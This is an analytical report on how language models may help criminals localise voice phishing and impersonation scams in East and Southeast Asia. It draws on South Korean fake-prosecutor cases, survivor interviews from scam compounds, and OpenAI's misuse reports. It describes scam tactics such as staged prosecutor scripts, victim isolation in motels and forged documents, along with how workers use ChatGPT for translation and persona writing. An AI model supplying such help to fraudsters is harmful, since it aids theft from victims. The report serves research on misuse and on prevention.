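# Language models and locally tailored fraud: voice phishing and impersonation scams in East and Southeast Asia

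## How scams are fitted to a country, and what uplift means

Voice phishing is telephone fraud in which the caller poses as a trusted person or institution to obtain money or data. It is one kind of impersonation scam, a fraud in which someone falsely claims to be a real institution, official, company or acquaintance, whether by call, text message, email or chat. In East and Southeast Asia, much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, which are guarded sites where many workers, some of them trafficked, commit fraud full time. These compounds are most often in Cambodia, Myanmar or Laos.

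An impersonation scam works only if it fits its target. People are unlikely to believe a threat from a prosecutor in a country where prosecutors never contact the public, or a bank's warning written in clumsy grammar. A locale is a country or community together with its language varieties, institutions, payment habits and social norms. Localisation means fitting a scam to one locale, and translation is only part of it. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, write and translate fluently in many languages, so the worry is that they now localise scams for criminals who could not do it themselves. It is hard to say how much they add, because criminals in the region were localising scams long before such models existed.

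### From Taiwan to the compounds

The regional industry began in Taiwan. *Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) traces it to criminal groups that ran phone scams there in the 1990s, moved to mainland China as the police caught up with them, and moved again to Southeast Asia in the early 2010s. Diplomatic Courier's *An Emerging Global Security Threat* reports that telecom fraud was prevalent in Taiwan between 2004 and 2008. The two accounts are compatible if the scams began in the 1990s and boomed in the 2000s, as arrest figures suggest. Susyan Jou, a criminologist at National Taipei University, told AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan's Scam Artists Go Global* (2016) that fraud arrests in Taiwan rose from 3,200 in 2001 to 31,000 in 2009, then fell to 15,000 by 2014. Chinese police counted 130,000 fraud cases in 2006 and 320,000 in 2013. Arrests reflect policing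 as well as crime, but falling arrests in Taiwan and rising cases in mainland China are consistent with relocation. Jou credited the fall in Taiwan to public awareness campaigns, stricter rules for opening bank accounts and a daily cap on transfers at cash machines. A crime-fighting pact between Taipei and Beijing, signed in 2009, added to the pressure.

The rings of that period had both Taiwanese and mainland Chinese members, and they mostly called people in mainland China. The callers shared a language with their victims, but they had to portray the Chinese police and banking system accurately.

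That changed as the industry grew. During the Covid-19 pandemic, travel restrictions emptied the region's casinos, hotels and resorts. Criminal networks filled them with recruits whose job was to defraud people worldwide, according to *Compound crime* (2025), a study by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC). The Diplomat's *The Origins of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2025), a review of the first book-length history of the industry, describes the resulting compounds as enclosed sites where people live and work under constant supervision. Franceschini and colleagues cite a count of more than 350 such sites in Cambodia and Myanmar, and Interpol records of trapped workers from at least 66 countries. Raids tend to displace the business. When Cambodia announced a crackdown in January 2026, many operations closed temporarily or moved their staff elsewhere.

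Ivan Franceschini said on a University of Melbourne podcast that ethnic Chinese crime groups run most of the compounds, but warned against treating the industry as a Chinese phenomenon. Managers now often target people whose language they do not speak, but they also hold a workforce that speaks dozens of languages, which they can use to localise scams.

### Four layers of local fit

A scam must first fit a country's institutions, because the person the scammer impersonates must have the power to do what he threatens. *Scams in modern societies* (2020) describes a Chinese "criminal investigation" scam in which a fake bank employee tells the victim that the police are investigating the victim's account for money laundering, then offers to connect the responsible officer. The victim's phone displays the number of a real police station. The victim then receives a link to an arrest warrant with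 their name and address and the stamps of state agencies. Each piece imitates something a Chinese citizen would recognise, so a scammer would have to rebuild nearly all of the story to use it in another country.

Fitting a scam to a local language involves register and accent as well as vocabulary and grammar. Korean verb endings mark the relation between speaker and listener, so a supposed prosecutor who uses the endings friends use with each other sounds wrong at once, even if the sentence is otherwise correct. The wrong accent or dialect can also reveal that a caller is an impostor. The right register depends on the role too. In Singapore, where casual talk often mixes English with Mandarin, Malay or Hokkien, a scammer posing as a friend may need to mix languages, while one posing as an official may need to avoid doing so.

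Which pressures work on a victim depends on social norms. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026), which labels the tactics in Chinese-context scam calls, includes a call in which a stranger tells a parent that a local gang is holding their son abroad and demands a ransom of one million yuan. The call relies on the parent's sense of duty to the child rather than on trust built up slowly. The warrant scam similarly relies on deference to officials. Shame matters mostly after the scam. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) notes that victims often feel embarrassment and guilt, which researchers believe keeps many of them from reporting the fraud. Scammers can keep using a scam for longer when few people report it.

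Channels are the apps, phone lines and payment methods that people in a locale use. *Robocalls* (2026) reports that scammers targeting people in Japan typically reach them by international phone call, then direct them to a video chat on LINE, a messaging app. A scammer targeting people in Vietnam would want to use Zalo instead. Commercial software already handles much of the work of using different channels. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), an investigation for the nonprofit C4ADS, examined tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One tool gathers LINE, WhatsApp, Telegram and other accounts on a single screen, and another works inside 14 platforms, including Zalo.

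A language model can help with some of these layers much more than others. It is best at register and phrasing. It may also have learned from its training text which agency issues a summons and what the document looks like, but it can get such details wrong, and a wrong detail may be worse for the scammer than none. It cannot supply a verified LINE account or a local bank account in somebody else's name.

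### The steps of an operation

Researchers call the ordered list of stages in an offence a crime script. Scripts vary in how detailed they are. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) divides a single Korean phone call from a fake prosecutor into five stages, while five broad steps are enough to describe a whole operation, from buying phone numbers to making the money disappear.

| Step | Typical work | Language work? |
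|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Buying contact databases; checking which numbers are active on which app | Mostly not |
| First contact | Calls, mass messages, approaches through dating or social media profiles | Yes, apart from the sending technology |
| Persuasion | Posing as the official or friend, answering doubts, building fear or trust | Almost entirely |
| Payment | Talking the victim through a transfer; running the fake investment site or receiving account | Partly |
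| Cash-out | Moving the money beyond recovery through borrowed accounts, cryptocurrency or couriers | Hardly at all |

Phone-fraud rings divided their work among specialists well before chatbots. Only the operators, who make the calls, talk to victims. Jou's description in AmCham Taiwan also lists buyers of personal data, providers of bank accounts, couriers who withdraw the cash, financiers, recruiters and technicians.

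Most workers in scam compounds talk to victims. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations. In these scams, a scammer builds an emotional bond by text over weeks, then steers the victim to a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform. The researchers mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, of whom about 87% handled first contact and trust-building, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% included managers, technical staff, launderers and the senior operators who extract the money.

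The 87% figure is behind many fears of automation, and it is a real reason to take them seriously. But it only counts workers in one division. It does not measure the share of cost or profit that depends on conversation, and it leaves out what the compound buys from outside, such as a ready-made copy of a trading website, which one trafficked worker priced at a little over 200 US dollars. Getting the money from the victim at the end also takes a lot of talking, yet insiders said that syndicates reserve this work for their most skilled people. Language work is therefore not the same as work a model can take over, even if the two overlap heavily.

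### What uplift means

Uplift is the difference a model makes to a scammer's results, compared with the best tools available without it:

U = Y(with model) − Y(with the best alternative)

Y is the result under discussion, which may be the success rate (the share of targets who pay), the number of targets one worker can handle, or the cost of each successful fraud. A positive U means help for the scammer, unless Y is the cost, in which case a negative U means help.

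Uplift has no settled meaning elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations use the term in contradictory ways. A paper from the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute has used the term for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes that every claim of uplift specify the people studied, the kind of AI access, the alternative it is compared with, the outcome and the period. The statement that a model "provides uplift for scams" includes almost none of these details.

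Researchers tend to neglect the alternative, the right-hand term in the formula. Showing that a model can write a plausible message in Thai gives a value only for the left-hand term. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this point about models whose parameters anyone can download. It defined marginal risk as the risk such models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. It surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse, including scams, and found that most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk.

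Uplift is measured against what a scammer would use without the model. For an organised group in this region, that includes native speakers, conventional machine translation, and scripts that have already worked on thousands of people. A Malaysian survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers copied and pasted prepared dialogue, after extensive training in how to manipulate people. A model that writes a competent opening message adds little to what such a group already has.

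Published tests often use a weaker alternative. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, put staged requests for help with fraud to fourteen models and graded the replies against what experts judged a web search would yield. About two thirds of replies were refusals or offered nothing beyond that level. The result is informative about a novice with a browser, but it could mislead in either direction about a compound. A reply may be more useful than a web search and still fall short of the compound's own playbook, while a model that reveals nothing new about fraud may still let a worker answer victims faster. The study divides fraud into six stages, from planning to scaling up, with no separate stage for cash-out.

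Even a careful researcher will have trouble keeping the alternative free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now have AI built in, so a comparison group with ordinary internet access may be using it too. Scam software raises the same problem. Di Girolamo found that the translation tool KT, which covers more than 100 languages, runs on four services that use large language models. A researcher who treats translation software as the alternative therefore has to specify whether it uses a language model.

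Local uplift is uplift within one locale, including any help that depends on knowing that locale. It can vary widely for the same model and the same criminals. A ring of Mandarin speakers who call mainland China may get no language benefit from the model, since they already speak Mandarin as well as their victims do. If the same ring targeted Japan and had no Japanese speakers, the benefit could be large, but it would be smaller if the ring could recruit Japanese speakers cheaply.

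The choice of Y matters as much as the choice of alternative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a worker with old scripts and conventional machine translation handles 40 targets a month, and a worker with a model handles 100. In both cases, one target in 40 pays, and each victim loses $4,000.

| Invented example, per worker per month | Best alternative | With model | U |
|---|---|---|---|
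| Success rate | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| Targets handled | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| Victims | 1 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Income | $4,000 | $10,000 | +$6,000 |
| Cost of worker and tools | $1,000 | $1,200 | +$200 |
| Cost per victim | $1,000 | $480 | −$520 |

An experiment that measured only persuasion would find no uplift here, although the worker's income has more than doubled. But the example assumes that the other steps can handle the extra victims. If the ring's borrowed bank accounts can move the money of only 1.5 victims per worker, income is capped at $6,000 and the gain falls from $6,000 to $2,000, before subtracting the extra $200 for the model.

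*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) included an economic analysis in which AI raised the profitability of phishing by up to 50 times. That figure is an upper bound for email, where contacting one more target costs almost nothing. Some insiders told Gressel and colleagues about pilots in the compounds in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. But in these interviews, from late 2024 and 2025, they also said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

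## Fake prosecutors on the phone in South Korea

A caller who poses as a South Korean prosecutor tells the victim that criminals have used a bank account in the victim's name, then takes the victim's money while claiming to check it. Police and researchers have documented this scam unusually well, and much of what they recorded happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their records therefore give a good idea of the best a scammer can do without a language model.

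The Korea Daily's *Voice Phishing Prevention* (2026) reports figures from Hwang Seong-hyun, a professor of police studies at Korea Cyber University. Cases in which voice phishers posed as public institutions rose from 3,384 in 2016 to 13,323 in 2025. The 2025 cases accounted for 78.6% of the 1.2578 trillion won that South Koreans lost to voice phishing that year, or about 74 million won (roughly 50,000 US dollars) per case. We can't tell from two annual figures nine years apart whether growth sped up after chatbots appeared.

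### Five stages of a call

*SCRIPTMIND*, several of whose authors work for the police, reconstructs the scam from 571 cases released by the Korean National Police Agency. It labels the purpose of the scammers' lines, counts how often one purpose follows another, and compares the counts with what chance would produce. Sequences that are far more common than chance would predict suggest a script, and the rest suggest improvisation. One excerpt concerns an account supposedly opened in May 2016, so at least some of the calls probably predate chatbots by years.

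In another part of the study, 98 people listened to a staged 40-line call and reported how suspicious they were at each stage. The last column below shows the average suspicion of the group that received no warnings during the call. The third column is an interpretation, because the study did not link the stages to Korean institutions.

| Stage | What the caller establishes | What the stage leans on in South Korea | Suspicion |
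|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A fake case | An investigation exists, and the caller is part of it | A prosecution service that for decades investigated crimes itself | 5.07 |
| 2. The victim's involvement | Accounts in the victim's name have turned up in the case | Laws that punish people who sell or lend a bank account | 4.80 |
| 3. A recorded interview | The phone call is now a formal statement | Respect for official procedure | 4.13 |
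| 4. Financial information | The investigator needs to know what the victim owns | The state's power to freeze accounts and trace money | 5.23 |
| 5. A summons | More questioning will follow | Real officers also summon people by phone | 4.43 |

The second stage depends heavily on Korean law. Criminals in South Korea move money through *daepo* accounts, which are held in someone else's name, and selling one is an offence. The caller leaves open whether the victim is an accomplice or has had their identity stolen. This gives an innocent person a strong reason to cooperate, because it seems to be the way to clear their name.

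Although participants knew the caller might be a scammer, their suspicion fell over the first three stages and rose again when the caller asked about money. Each group had only about 33 people, and nobody's savings were at stake, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores. The pattern suggests that much of the persuasion happens in the early stages, before the caller asks for anything. A test that only had a model write a convincing opening would not show when people become wary again.

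### Prosecutor Kim Min-su

In September 2026, police in Busan announced 67 arrests in a group whose callers had used the name "Prosecutor Kim Min-su". The group ran call centres in China and elsewhere from August 2015 to July 2021 and took about 5 billion won, according to 황 (2026), in *[영상] 검찰·금융기관 사칭해 50억 가로챈 보이스피싱 일당 무더기 검거*. *취준생 죽음 내몬 ‘검사 김민수’ 사칭 조직 총책 잡혔다* (2026), in the daily Seoul Shinmun (서울신문), puts the number of victims at 250. One of them, a job-seeker in their twenties, died after the scam. 이 (2026), in *김민수 검사 사칭 보이스피싱 중국인 총책 등 67명 검거*, reported that the alleged ringleader is a Chinese national in their thirties.

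The group stopped in 2021, so its success can't be attributed to a chatbot. It still tailored its scam closely to South Korea. Callers supported their story with forged civil-servant identity cards and links to a fake official document that included the victim's name and a summary of the case. Relay devices made calls from abroad appear to come from numbers starting with 010, the South Korean mobile prefix. When a phone company blocked a number, the group replaced the SIM card.

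The group also ran a scam aimed at people in debt. A caller posing as a lender offered to refinance the victim's loan at a lower rate and had the victim install a malicious app. Another caller, posing as an official from a body such as the Financial Supervisory Service, the country's financial regulator, then collected the supposed repayment of the old loan.

Gangs also passed such methods on. In October 2026, Busan police described a gang leader who had taken about 1.5 billion won from 145 people between 2013 and 2015 by posing as a lender. *수백명 울린 보이스피싱 총책, 국제공조에 덜미* (박, 2026) reports that he learned the method from the "Team Leader Kim Mi-young" gang, which Koreans regard as the first generation of voice phishers. Police also arrested a separate suspect, who denies the charges, for allegedly supplying gangs in 2018 and 2019 with an app that intercepts phone calls. A victim with such an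 app on their phone who calls the bank to check may reach the gang instead. New gangs could therefore get both a proven method and supporting software years before a language model could have helped with either.

### Confinement in motels

Several groups that police broke up in 2026 had persuaded victims to stay alone in a motel and cut off contact with other people, a tactic Korean newspapers call "self-confinement". A group based in Bangkok used it to take about 6.7 billion won from 68 people. Its members posed as prosecutors, prosecution investigators and staff of the Financial Supervisory Service. They showed victims fake arrest warrants and coerced them into taking nude photographs for a supposed physical examination, according to 서울신문's *모텔 가두고 “신체검사”라며 나체사진 요구…67억 뜯은 보이스피싱 조직* (2026). 이데일리's *검사 말 믿고 모텔서 벗었는데…" 67억 뜯은 피싱범* (2026) adds that the group described the money as a court deposit.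 This imitated a real procedure in which Korean defendants deposit money with a court, usually to compensate the people they have harmed.

A group in Ho Chi Minh City also impersonated a court clerk. *피해자 ‘셀프 감금’ 81억 뜯은 베트남 거점 피싱조직…54명 무더기 체포* (서울신문, 2026) reports that police arrested 54 of its members. *일단 모텔로 가세요”…58억 뜯은 ‘셀프감금’ 보이스피싱 조직* (오, 2026) reports that another group moved from Southeast Asia to Kazakhstan to escape the police and continued its scams there.

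| Group | Victims | Total taken (won) | Average per victim (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kim Min-su", China, 2015–2021 | 250 | 5.0 billion | 20 million |
| Kazakhstan, self-confinement | about 100 | 5.8 billion | 58 million |
| Ho Chi Minh City, self-confinement | 110 | 8.1 billion | 74 million |
| Bangkok, self-confinement | 68 | 6.7 billion | 99 million |

On average, the groups that isolated their victims took three to five times as much from each one. Isolation may not explain the whole difference. Prices and incomes rose between the cases, the Kim Min-su group also ran its loan scam, and police may be more likely to trace victims who lost a great deal. The self-confinement cases also came to light late enough that some gang members could have used a chatbot. But the tactics police describe rely on isolation, fear and shame, which a patient gang can create by telephone without one.

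On 22 October 2026, police found a man in his thirties in a Seoul motel, where he had taken leave from work to spend three days alone writing 45 pages of apologies for a fake prosecutor. 정 (2026), in *연차까지 내고 모텔행..보이스피싱에 속아 반성문 45장 쓴 30대*, reports that he had already sent 31 million won and borrowed more, and that officers persuaded him to stop before he lost another 42 million. The apologies also fit local practice, because Korean defendants often submit letters of remorse to judges in the hope of a lighter sentence.

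Hwang told The Korea Daily that these scams work more by controlling the setting in which victims make decisions than by feeding them false information. If that is right, better wording can help the scammers only to a limited extent. A victim who has stopped talking to family and friends has nobody to point out that the story is odd, even if the caller tells it clumsily.

### A new agency and an old story

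In October 2026, South Korea reorganised the institutions that the scammers impersonate. It opened a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency to take over major investigations and left indictments and trials to a separate prosecution office. A joint voice phishing unit led by prosecutors closed on 2 October. In four years it had indicted 526 people in detention and recovered about 36 billion won (고, 2026, *보이스피싱 합동수사단, 4년간 526명 구속 기소…범죄수익 360억원 환수*). That is about 3% of what voice phishing cost the country in 2025 alone.

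Four days after the new agency opened, a man in his forties received a call from someone who claimed to be one of its investigators. The caller said that a *daepo* account had turned up and demanded an in-person interview, according to 서울신문's *[단독]수사도 전에 ‘보이스피싱’이 먼저 왔다…개청 나흘 만에 등장한 ‘중수청 사칭’ 피싱* (2026). The newspaper treats the call as suspected voice phishing. A single call is little evidence of how common the new version is or how well it works.

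Four days was enough time because the change was small. The caller replaced the name of the institution and kept the old story about a suspicious account. Scammers could also have prepared well in advance, since parliament had passed the reform about a year earlier. A chatbot could have made the same edit in seconds, but that would have saved a fluent Korean speaker very little work.

A group in Cambodia made larger changes to adapt the scam for Koreans living abroad, who might wonder why a prosecutor in Seoul was calling them. According to 서울신문's *마약범죄 연루”…재외동포 속여 123억 가로챈 보이스피싱 일당 구속* (2026), the group's callers posed first as consular staff, then as a prosecutor and then as a financial supervisor, and accused victims of involvement in drug crime. The fake consular calls made the later ones more believable. Police arrested ten members over losses of 12.3 billion won, far more than the Kim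 Min-su group took in six years.

The man in the Seoul motel still believed the fake prosecutor almost three weeks after the new agency opened. Victims may not yet know how the law has changed their institutions, so a gang gains less than one might expect from a model with fully up-to-date knowledge of Korean government.

A model therefore has little to add to the script of an established Korean-speaking gang. It could help more with keeping a victim frightened and isolated for days, which takes up a lot of a caller's time. If a model took over part of that work, each caller could handle more victims. It might also help inexperienced callers cope with unexpected questions. None of the cases above shows that either has happened. A gang with no Korean speakers would probably gain the most, but it would also need a convincing voice for its phone calls.

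### Accent and synthetic voices

According to a familiar account in South Korea, early callers were often ethnic Koreans from China whose accents gave them away, and gangs then hired South Koreans. The claim about accents is plausible but poorly documented, and how often an accent ended a call is unknown.

The evidence that foreign bosses recruit South Koreans is much better. The four leaders of the Lungo Company, a group in Pattaya, Thailand, were all Chinese nationals. Through recruiters, they promised South Koreans good money and a luxury villa for call-centre work, then took their passports and forced them to commit fraud. *여성 사칭해 "라이브 방송 보라"…151억 뜯은 피싱 조직원 추가 기소* (박, 2026) reports that the group took about 15.1 billion won from 705 people in 2025 through several scams, including posing as investigators. Police arrested 32 of its Korean members. *12 Koreans arrested in Thailand over alleged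 voice phishing operation* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Thai police raided a house near Bangkok in September 2026 and detained twelve South Koreans and one Chinese national who had allegedly posed as prosecutors or other officials. Police also found scripts and a list of Korean victims.

These cases fit the familiar account, but they do not prove that gangs recruited South Koreans for their accent. South Korean recruits also know how the country's banks and officials behave. The Kim Min-su group, which lured people in their early and mid twenties with advertisements for well-paid part-time work, used some of them only to register bank accounts and SIM cards in their names. Still, if accent was once a barrier, gangs got around it by recruiting South Koreans, without using software.

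Courts sentenced 21 members of the Lungo Company to between five and a half and thirteen years in prison. If such sentences make South Koreans harder to recruit, artificial voices become more useful to gangs, even if they are no better than human ones.

Voice conversion or synthetic speech could supply such a voice. Voice conversion makes one person sound like another as they talk. Ordinary voice conversion largely keeps the speaker's rhythm and pronunciation, so much of a foreign accent would remain. Synthetic speech turns text into sound and can avoid the accent altogether, but it would need a language model to write the text quickly enough for a live conversation.

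Public claims that South Korean scammers use these tools are so far mostly predictions and general remarks. The Asia Business Daily's *Police University Institute of Security Policy* reports the institute's December 2025 forecast of an increase in phone scams that use AI to imitate the voices of acquaintances. The forecast has no case counts, and it mainly concerns a different fraud, since a fake prosecutor doesn't have to imitate a voice the victim knows. Hwang said that synthetic voices and deepfakes have made it easier to impersonate officials as well as relatives, but he gave no figures. In the Kim Min-su, Lungo and Bangkok-area cases, police arrested people whose job was to make the calls or support the callers.

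South Korea may be able to replace some of this guesswork with data. In 2023, the reporter Sung described a government system that matches phishers' voices across recordings and groups the callers into gangs. Investigators had previously used Russian and British software, which struggled to tell Korean speakers apart. The National Forensic Service planned to run the new system on about 10,000 recordings of scammers. If the service also checked old and new recordings for signs of artificial speech, it could estimate how common artificial voices have become, although it would miss convincing fakes.

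## ChatGPT in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia

Scam compounds have a harder language problem than South Korean gangs, which could hire native Korean speakers as callers. Workers in one room may be writing to people in Japan, Indonesia and Texas without speaking any of their languages, so language models should help here if they help scammers anywhere. Survivors, investigators and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, all report that compounds use ChatGPT. It is less clear what the compounds gain from it apart from translation.

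### What workers use it for

The best evidence from inside the compounds comes from Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 people between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were other insiders, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. They began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said that ChatGPT was part of daily operations.

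Workers routinely used ChatGPT in three ways. They pasted in rough drafts of messages and asked for rewrites in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They used it to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. They also pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole chat, and asked for a reply that fitted the conversation.

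More ambitious uses were still at the pilot stage, and fewer than 35% of the 34 described them. Some operations had a model write many variants of the "wrong number" message that opens a conversation. Managers also handed out collections of prompts that had worked well, and some operations tested having one worker answer several victims at once.

In the routine uses, a person still pastes each message into ChatGPT and copies out each reply. ChatGPT could speed up the scripted chat that occupied 87% of staff in the Myanmar division, but the interviews do not show that it had replaced those workers.

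All 34 scam workers interviewed had worked with ChatGPT, which is strong evidence that the practice is common, but the interviews can't establish its exact frequency. If the 34 had been a random sample of scam workers, the true share would very likely be above 90%. But the researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and interviewed only those who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. Several may have come from the same compound, and compounds that nobody leaves are missing from the sample.

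One worker who spoke no English said that ChatGPT was "much better than google translate" because it could write in different emotional tones. The worker couldn't judge the English directly, but could see whether victims kept replying. The remark suggests that ChatGPT gives scammers some uplift over conventional machine translation, but not how much more money it brings in.

Insiders also said managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. As a result, an American company can see part of what the compounds are doing.

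### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI bans accounts that it links to scams and publishes some of the cases. In February 2025, *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) and *Task scam* (2025) described two networks that appeared to operate from Cambodia. A task scam offers easy paid work, then demands that victims pay money in before they can withdraw their supposed earnings. *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) described another network in June. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added two cases, which OpenAI named "Date Bait" and "False Witness". *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the latest case, a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border.

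| Network and date of report | Languages or targets | Main uses of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Romance and investment scam, February 2025 | Japanese, Chinese, English | Translating chats; writing some replies in character |
| Fake-review jobs, February 2025 | Urdu, English | Translating chats with people who answered job offers |
| "Wrong Number" task scam, June 2025 | English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German, Haitian Creole | Translating to and from Chinese |
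| "Date Bait" romance and task scam, February 2026 | Indonesian men | Advertisements, an automated chatbot, messages to victims, translation between staff |
| "False Witness" recovery scam, February 2026 | People who had already lost money to fraud | Translation, replies in a lawyer's style, forged credentials |
| Poipet network, July 2026 | Not stated | Fake personas, translation, forged documents, staff administration |

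Translation appears in every row. The agreement between OpenAI's records and the interviews is persuasive because the two sources miss different things. Survivors can describe only the rooms they worked in, and OpenAI can see only requests to its own models from accounts it has caught.

The scammers in the "Wrong Number" case did not need a model for every message. People who answered their first text message received introductory messages on WhatsApp and Telegram that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes these as routine messages that would suit almost any conversation. A scammer can translate such a message once and reuse it thousands of times. A model is more useful when a victim replies in Kinyarwanda with a question that the script doesn't cover.

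By October 2025, OpenAI had concluded that most of the scammers it banned were adding AI to existing methods rather than inventing new ones. Its report *Scam operations* (2025) also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. This ratio doesn't measure money lost or saved, and one successful fraud can cost more than many correct warnings save.

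These networks' earnings are hard to establish. In the romance case, some targets recognised the scam and said so in the chat. OpenAI thought the fake-review scam probably succeeded with few of its targets. "Date Bait" seems to have done better, since its operators' own messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those claims, and it identified targeted social media advertising as a key driver of engagement. None of the cases shows what the same people would have earned with older translation software, so we can't tell from them how much ChatGPT increased the scammers' earnings.

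The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated 2025 scam losses at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, according to NDTV's *Cybercrime Gangs Extorted Over $88 Billion In Scams From Asia-Pacific*. That range covers scams with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the loss involved AI.

### Beyond translation

Language has by far the most evidence of the four layers of local fit, and ChatGPT's help with it goes beyond translation. A recruitment agency in Kenya promised Duncan Okindo a customer service job in Bangkok. He instead spent four months in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar near the Thai border, where he posed as a rich investor to defraud American estate agents. He told Reuters that he and other workers used ChatGPT to sound like Americans, including by using local expressions. His characters included Texas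 cattle ranchers and Alabama soybean farmers.

English is an official language in Kenya, so Okindo probably needed the model more for American English than for English in general. He also used it to answer questions about cryptocurrency and the housing market in particular American towns. He could have found many of those facts with a search engine, but more slowly, and he would have had to write the reply himself. Reuters could not confirm every detail of his account. According to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a Kenyan charity confirmed that he was freed from the compounds, and his story resembled those of about a dozen other forced workers.

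The "False Witness" scammers also asked for replies in American English, and the romance scammers of February 2025 sometimes asked for the voice of a flirtatious young woman. These requests all concern register or national variety, but the best examples involve the United States. Neither the survivors nor OpenAI describes a worker asking for the right Korean verb endings, Singapore's mixture of languages or a regional dialect of Thai. The closest Asian example is Cantonese, which insiders listed among their target languages.

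There is less evidence about institutions. The "False Witness" network posed as American law firms and as the FBI's internet crime unit, and it used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar association card and false attorney registration records. It also claimed in its messages that the International Criminal Court supervised its work. That court tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences, and has no role in recovering money for American fraud victims. OpenAI does not establish whether the scammers or the model came up with the claim. Either way, the messages contained a basic mistake about institutions despite their fluent legal English, though a desperate victim might not have noticed it.

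The Poipet network most resembles the fake prosecutors in South Korea. Its members posed as law enforcement agencies, accused people of serious crimes and demanded fines. They also generated images of passports and legal notices. But OpenAI names neither the agencies nor the victims' countries, so outsiders cannot check whether the notices looked like genuine local documents. Image generation may make forgeries cheaper or quicker to produce, but the "Prosecutor Kim Min-su" group was using forged identity cards and official papers before ChatGPT existed.

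The most promising case of ChatGPT helping scammers exploit local social norms is "Date Bait", a fake dating and escort service for Indonesian men with a taste for luxury, but there is no sign that the model supplied knowledge of those norms. The operators used ChatGPT to write advertisements, and a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The scam could have exploited shame as well as desire, because men who lose money to a supposed escort service may be too embarrassed to report it. The centre already employed Indonesian speakers, and its Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with them, so those workers could have explained what Indonesian men would find tempting or shameful.

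Channels depend mostly on conventional software. "Date Bait" victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet, and the scammers still needed accounts to receive the money. They used ChatGPT for technical help with their website and with connecting a chatbot to it. This help was useful, but little of it was specific to Indonesia.

Commercial scam software may help workers tailor a persona to a profession more than to a country. Di Girolamo found that the translation tool KT included a role-play chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users can give the chatbot knowledge about an industry, which it retains for later conversations, to help them pose as specialists. All four of KT's chatbots seem to reply in Chinese by default, even to questions in other languages, so they are probably better suited to coaching Chinese-speaking workers than to writing directly to victims. Di Girolamo worked from the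 tools' code and marketing and from interviews with scammers. These sources show which features the tools offered, but not how often workers used each one.

### Why compounds still use people

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than full automation. They were comparing the cost of labour with the price of using a model through an API, a paid connection that lets software send requests to the model automatically. A worker using ChatGPT by hand does not need API access, and many of the workers in Okindo's room used the free version.

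The interviews give no figures for either cost. Besides any wage, the compound may pay a trafficker for the worker, and it has to provide food, housing and guards. It can also make money from the worker directly. One insider's family paid $40,000 for a release from Myanmar, and compounds keep workers in debt by charging inflated prices for basic amenities. Ransoms and debt payments make forced labour cheaper for the compound, and in some cases could exceed what it spends on a worker.

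Whether a language model would be cheaper than a worker depends heavily on the model's price, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a worker costs a compound $400 a month, of which it recovers an average of $150 through charges and ransoms, for a net cost of $250. The worker sends 1,000 replies a shift over 30 shifts a month. At two cents a reply, a model would cost $600 for the same work, so the compound would keep the worker. At half a cent, the model would cost $150 and be cheaper if it performed equally well, though the compound would also have to pay for technical staff and for replacing banned accounts.

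Gressel and colleagues noted that API prices were already falling and expected automation to spread. In February 2026, senior Interpol officials said that AI tools were inexpensive and helped scam centres reach more people and move quickly to new targets and locations (The Star, *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims*, 2026). Their remarks are consistent with compounds either giving AI to their workers or replacing workers with it. OpenAI's 2026 reports do not compare the costs either, so the insiders' claim may be out of date, although no one has shown that it is wrong.

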